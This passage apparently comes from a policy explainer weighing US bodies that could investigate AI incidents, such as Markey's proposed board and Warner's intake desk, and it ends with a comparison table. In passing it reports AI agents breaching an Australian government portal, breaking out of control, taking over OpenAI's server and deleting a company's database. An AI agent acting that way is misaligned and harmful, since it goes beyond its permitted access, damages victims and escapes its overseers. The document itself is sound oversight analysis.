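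Companies' control over disclosure also affects victims. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it didn't notify his government until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox. Reuters reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them.

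The October guidance recommends outside auditors, but companies are free to ignore it.

### A federal board of investigations

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a new body, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and could subpoena witnesses. Johnson reports that it would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as "near misses", weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in regulation.

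The board would not assign legal fault or liability, and it would work separately from enforcement. Engineers might therefore speak more freely to its investigators. But that wording does not clearly prevent a victim's lawyer from using the board's findings, so companies may remain cautious.

Subpoenas would be a large improvement on the present arrangement. With them, investigators looking into the July break-in could also have asked about the warning signs in May and June.

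The board's scope is much narrower than its name suggests. It would not investigate a chatbot's medical advice, a biased hiring tool or a coding agent that deleted a small company's database. It probably would not cover the Australian portal either, because the portal was not part of the US government or US infrastructure. Hugging Face would qualify only if the board treated it as part of the IT sector. The takeover of OpenAI's own server might count as a near miss.

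Markey argues that the public is learning important details "piecemeal" and that companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. The board would therefore presumably publish its findings, though it would have to leave out unfixed flaws. It would also be slow, because the Senate would have to confirm its members before they could start, and a serious investigation takes months.

A separate bipartisan bill followed in November, during a series of technology outages. It would create a cyber and AI review board, add safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

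Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. House Democrats indicated on December 2 that they planned to investigate AI companies and seek new rules in response to the agents' hacks. Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing the laws it already had, as Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. That complaint is a fair challenge to a board whose job would be to write reports, although its investigators might also find out which laws went unenforced.

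### Comparing the options

The table compares the six main options. "Independence" means independence from AI companies. The entries for bodies that don't exist yet are partly guesses.

| Option | Harm without an attacker | Speed | Legal protection for reporters | Independence | Public findings | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger role for CISA | Outside its current scope | Can take reports now | 2015 law, for data on attacks | High | Advisories, without victims' names | Short of staff |
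| Existing ISACs | Only if members choose to share it | Can take reports now | Same law | Depends on the members | Few | Already operating |
| AI-ISAC | Probably not | Undecided after 16 months | Same law | Low if developers run it | Few | Undecided |
| AI as a critical sector | No | Needs a designation first | Same law | High | Same as CISA | Free services, from a stretched agency |
| Warner's intake desk | Yes, for danger to life, health, property or the environment | Up to a year to set up | Confidentiality, but no shield from lawsuits | High, though it consults developers | Public database | No money in the database section |
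| Markey's board | Only break-ins by AI agents | Slow | No finding of fault, but subpoenas | High | Likely | Its own experts, if Congress pays for them |

People will weigh these tests differently. A company's lawyer may care most about liability, while a family that has lost a child may want public findings and someone who can demand records. A hospital whose chatbot is still running needs a fast answer, and none of the new bodies would provide one soon.

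The options also do different jobs, so choosing one needn't rule out the others. CISA and the existing ISACs are the best places to report an attack, because they can warn other likely victims within days. An AI-ISAC would add the most if large developers used it to compare how their models fail, but its planned focus on security threats makes that less likely. Markey's board makes sense for a handful of major cases a year.

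If Congress created only one new body, Warner's intake desk would probably do the most good. It is the only option designed to accept both a hospital's report of a wrong dose and a developer's report of a runaway agent, and it could match reports that now go to different offices. It would need money, protection from lawsuits for people who report in good faith, and staff who could call the right regulator the same day. Without these, it could become another database that records dangers months after patients needed help.

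CISA and NIST could try a small version without waiting for a new law. CISA could ask people who report an incident whether it may send NIST a copy of the report if it finds no attacker, and NIST could keep a list of contacts at the agencies that deal with medicines, consumer products and discrimination. The hospital would still have to switch off its own chatbot, but its report could reach NIST even if CISA found no attacker.
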